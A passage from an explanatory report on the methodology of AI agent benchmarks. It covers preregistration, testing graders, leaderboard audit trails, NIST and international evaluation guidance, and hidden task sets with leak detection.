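The threshold for the food logs was lenient, and about a quarter of the results in that task crossed it. A combination chosen because it had produced a false finding crossed it again with the next model 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other combination. The method therefore removed nearly all the advantage of picking a convenient setup, but a researcher would still need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The method detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model would have.

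Agent developers could use this method to test whether a harness helps models in general, but they would also need new tasks, because the method holds out only the model. A prompt that tells the agent which file contains a particular bug will help the next model on the old tasks too.

In June 2026, researchers registered the hypothesis that faults which get worse as an agent makes progress do more harm than constant faults of the same average severity. Their first experiment, reported that September in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found no difference for any of three models. The researchers disclosed that they had departed from their plan by using a different measure, which did not capture some of the ways an agent could gain or lose points.

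They then reran the experiment as registered. Llama and Claude again showed no effect, but GPT-5 did slightly worse with escalating faults, by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.034). Under the plan, an effect in one leading reasoning model was enough to confirm the hypothesis. However, the plan specified the grader described earlier, which checks only the form of an agent's work. When the researchers compared the same work with the correct data, GPT-5's difference almost disappeared. The original result also would not have met the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for testing three models requires.

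The researchers reported that the grader had produced the predicted result, although they could have announced a successful preregistered prediction. Preregistration had prevented them from choosing a grader after seeing the results, but it couldn't ensure that the grader measured the right thing. Such flaws are common. Ndzomga cites a 2025 audit by Zhu and colleagues that found that, in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks, a trivial agent could pass some tasks or the grader accepted wrong results.

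Teams should therefore test the grader before they register a plan. In the fault experiment, researchers do this by submitting correct, empty, invented and duplicated work and checking the grades. On TAU-bench, the official grader passed a correct conversation, and it failed copies in which the researchers had corrupted the answer or the database entry.

### Audit trails and official guidance

Leaderboards could require much of this information before accepting a score. In an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit results and second score described earlier, and list requirements that the tests impose but the task descriptions don't mention. It would also describe what the organisers had done to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remained.

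Companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it noted evidence that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic reported that its checks had flagged some problems on three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that both companies kept reporting the scores.

These items mostly concern the benchmark. To judge a particular entry, readers also need the developer's record of the runs and configurations it tried, and the date it froze the agent. Leaderboard organisers could ask for this on the submission form, although they would have to trust developers about private runs.

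Official guidance now covers several of the same steps. The most direct comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It advises evaluators to divide a benchmark into three separate parts:

- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things by hand
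- a tuning set with 70% to 80% of the tasks
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, for the final result only

The Network calls tuning on the final tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. It tells evaluators to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results, and describes preregistration as best practice.

The suggested split would leave only 100 to 150 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for the final test. With the 15% disagreement assumed earlier, a test that small would reliably detect only differences of about 9 to 10 points. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and recommends calculating how many tasks are needed. A team that wants to confirm a small improvement would need to keep far more tasks for the final test. The Network formally excludes agents from its guidance because they raise extra problems,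 but says many of the practices apply to them too.

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released draft voluntary guidance for comment. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers agents and has sections on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton researchers, NIST asks evaluators to document their settings, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each task. It treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show how consistent an agent is.

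NIST has also begun testing models on data that their developers can't see. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the first tests cover image analysis, so they don't yet help anyone choosing an agent. Participation is voluntary, and the programme will start with only a few datasets. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* adds that NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results.

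### Leaks, hidden faults and cost

Hidden tasks can leak, either through published scores or when organisers send them to a company's servers. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, divides its questions into three similar parts. The organisers publish one part for development, keep another secret for the leaderboard, and hold 672 questions in reserve to replace the secret part if it leaks.

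They also compare each model's scores on the public and secret parts. If a model does much better on the public part, they conclude that it has seen those questions. ARC Prize makes a similar comparison. But this check can't detect a model that has seen both parts, which is one reason to have a reserve. Benchmarks that can generate new cases automatically, as the power-systems benchmark does, can replace leaked ones more easily.

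Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks. Organisers can help by publishing some tasks drawn in the same way as the secret ones, because both groups probably have similar faults. They can also let outside reviewers inspect the secret tasks in confidence, and publish each secret set when they retire it. These checks are less thorough than letting everyone inspect the tasks, so readers have to trust the organisers of a hidden test more.

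Running a large test may cost less than people expect. Running two agents once on 1,300 tasks would cost about $3,200 at about $1.24 per attempt, the price of the leading Terminal-Bench 2.1 entry. Creating 1,300 good tasks is harder. If reviewers rejected tasks at the same rate as OpenAI's did for SWE-bench Verified, organisers would have to review about 4,100 tasks to keep 1,300.

Models also change so quickly that a careful test may describe a model that people no longer use. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, someone who registered a plan on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next qualifying model. A result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, but organisers can rerun the test with the same claim, rules and analysis. They can also reuse the hidden tasks if nobody has tuned an agent on them.
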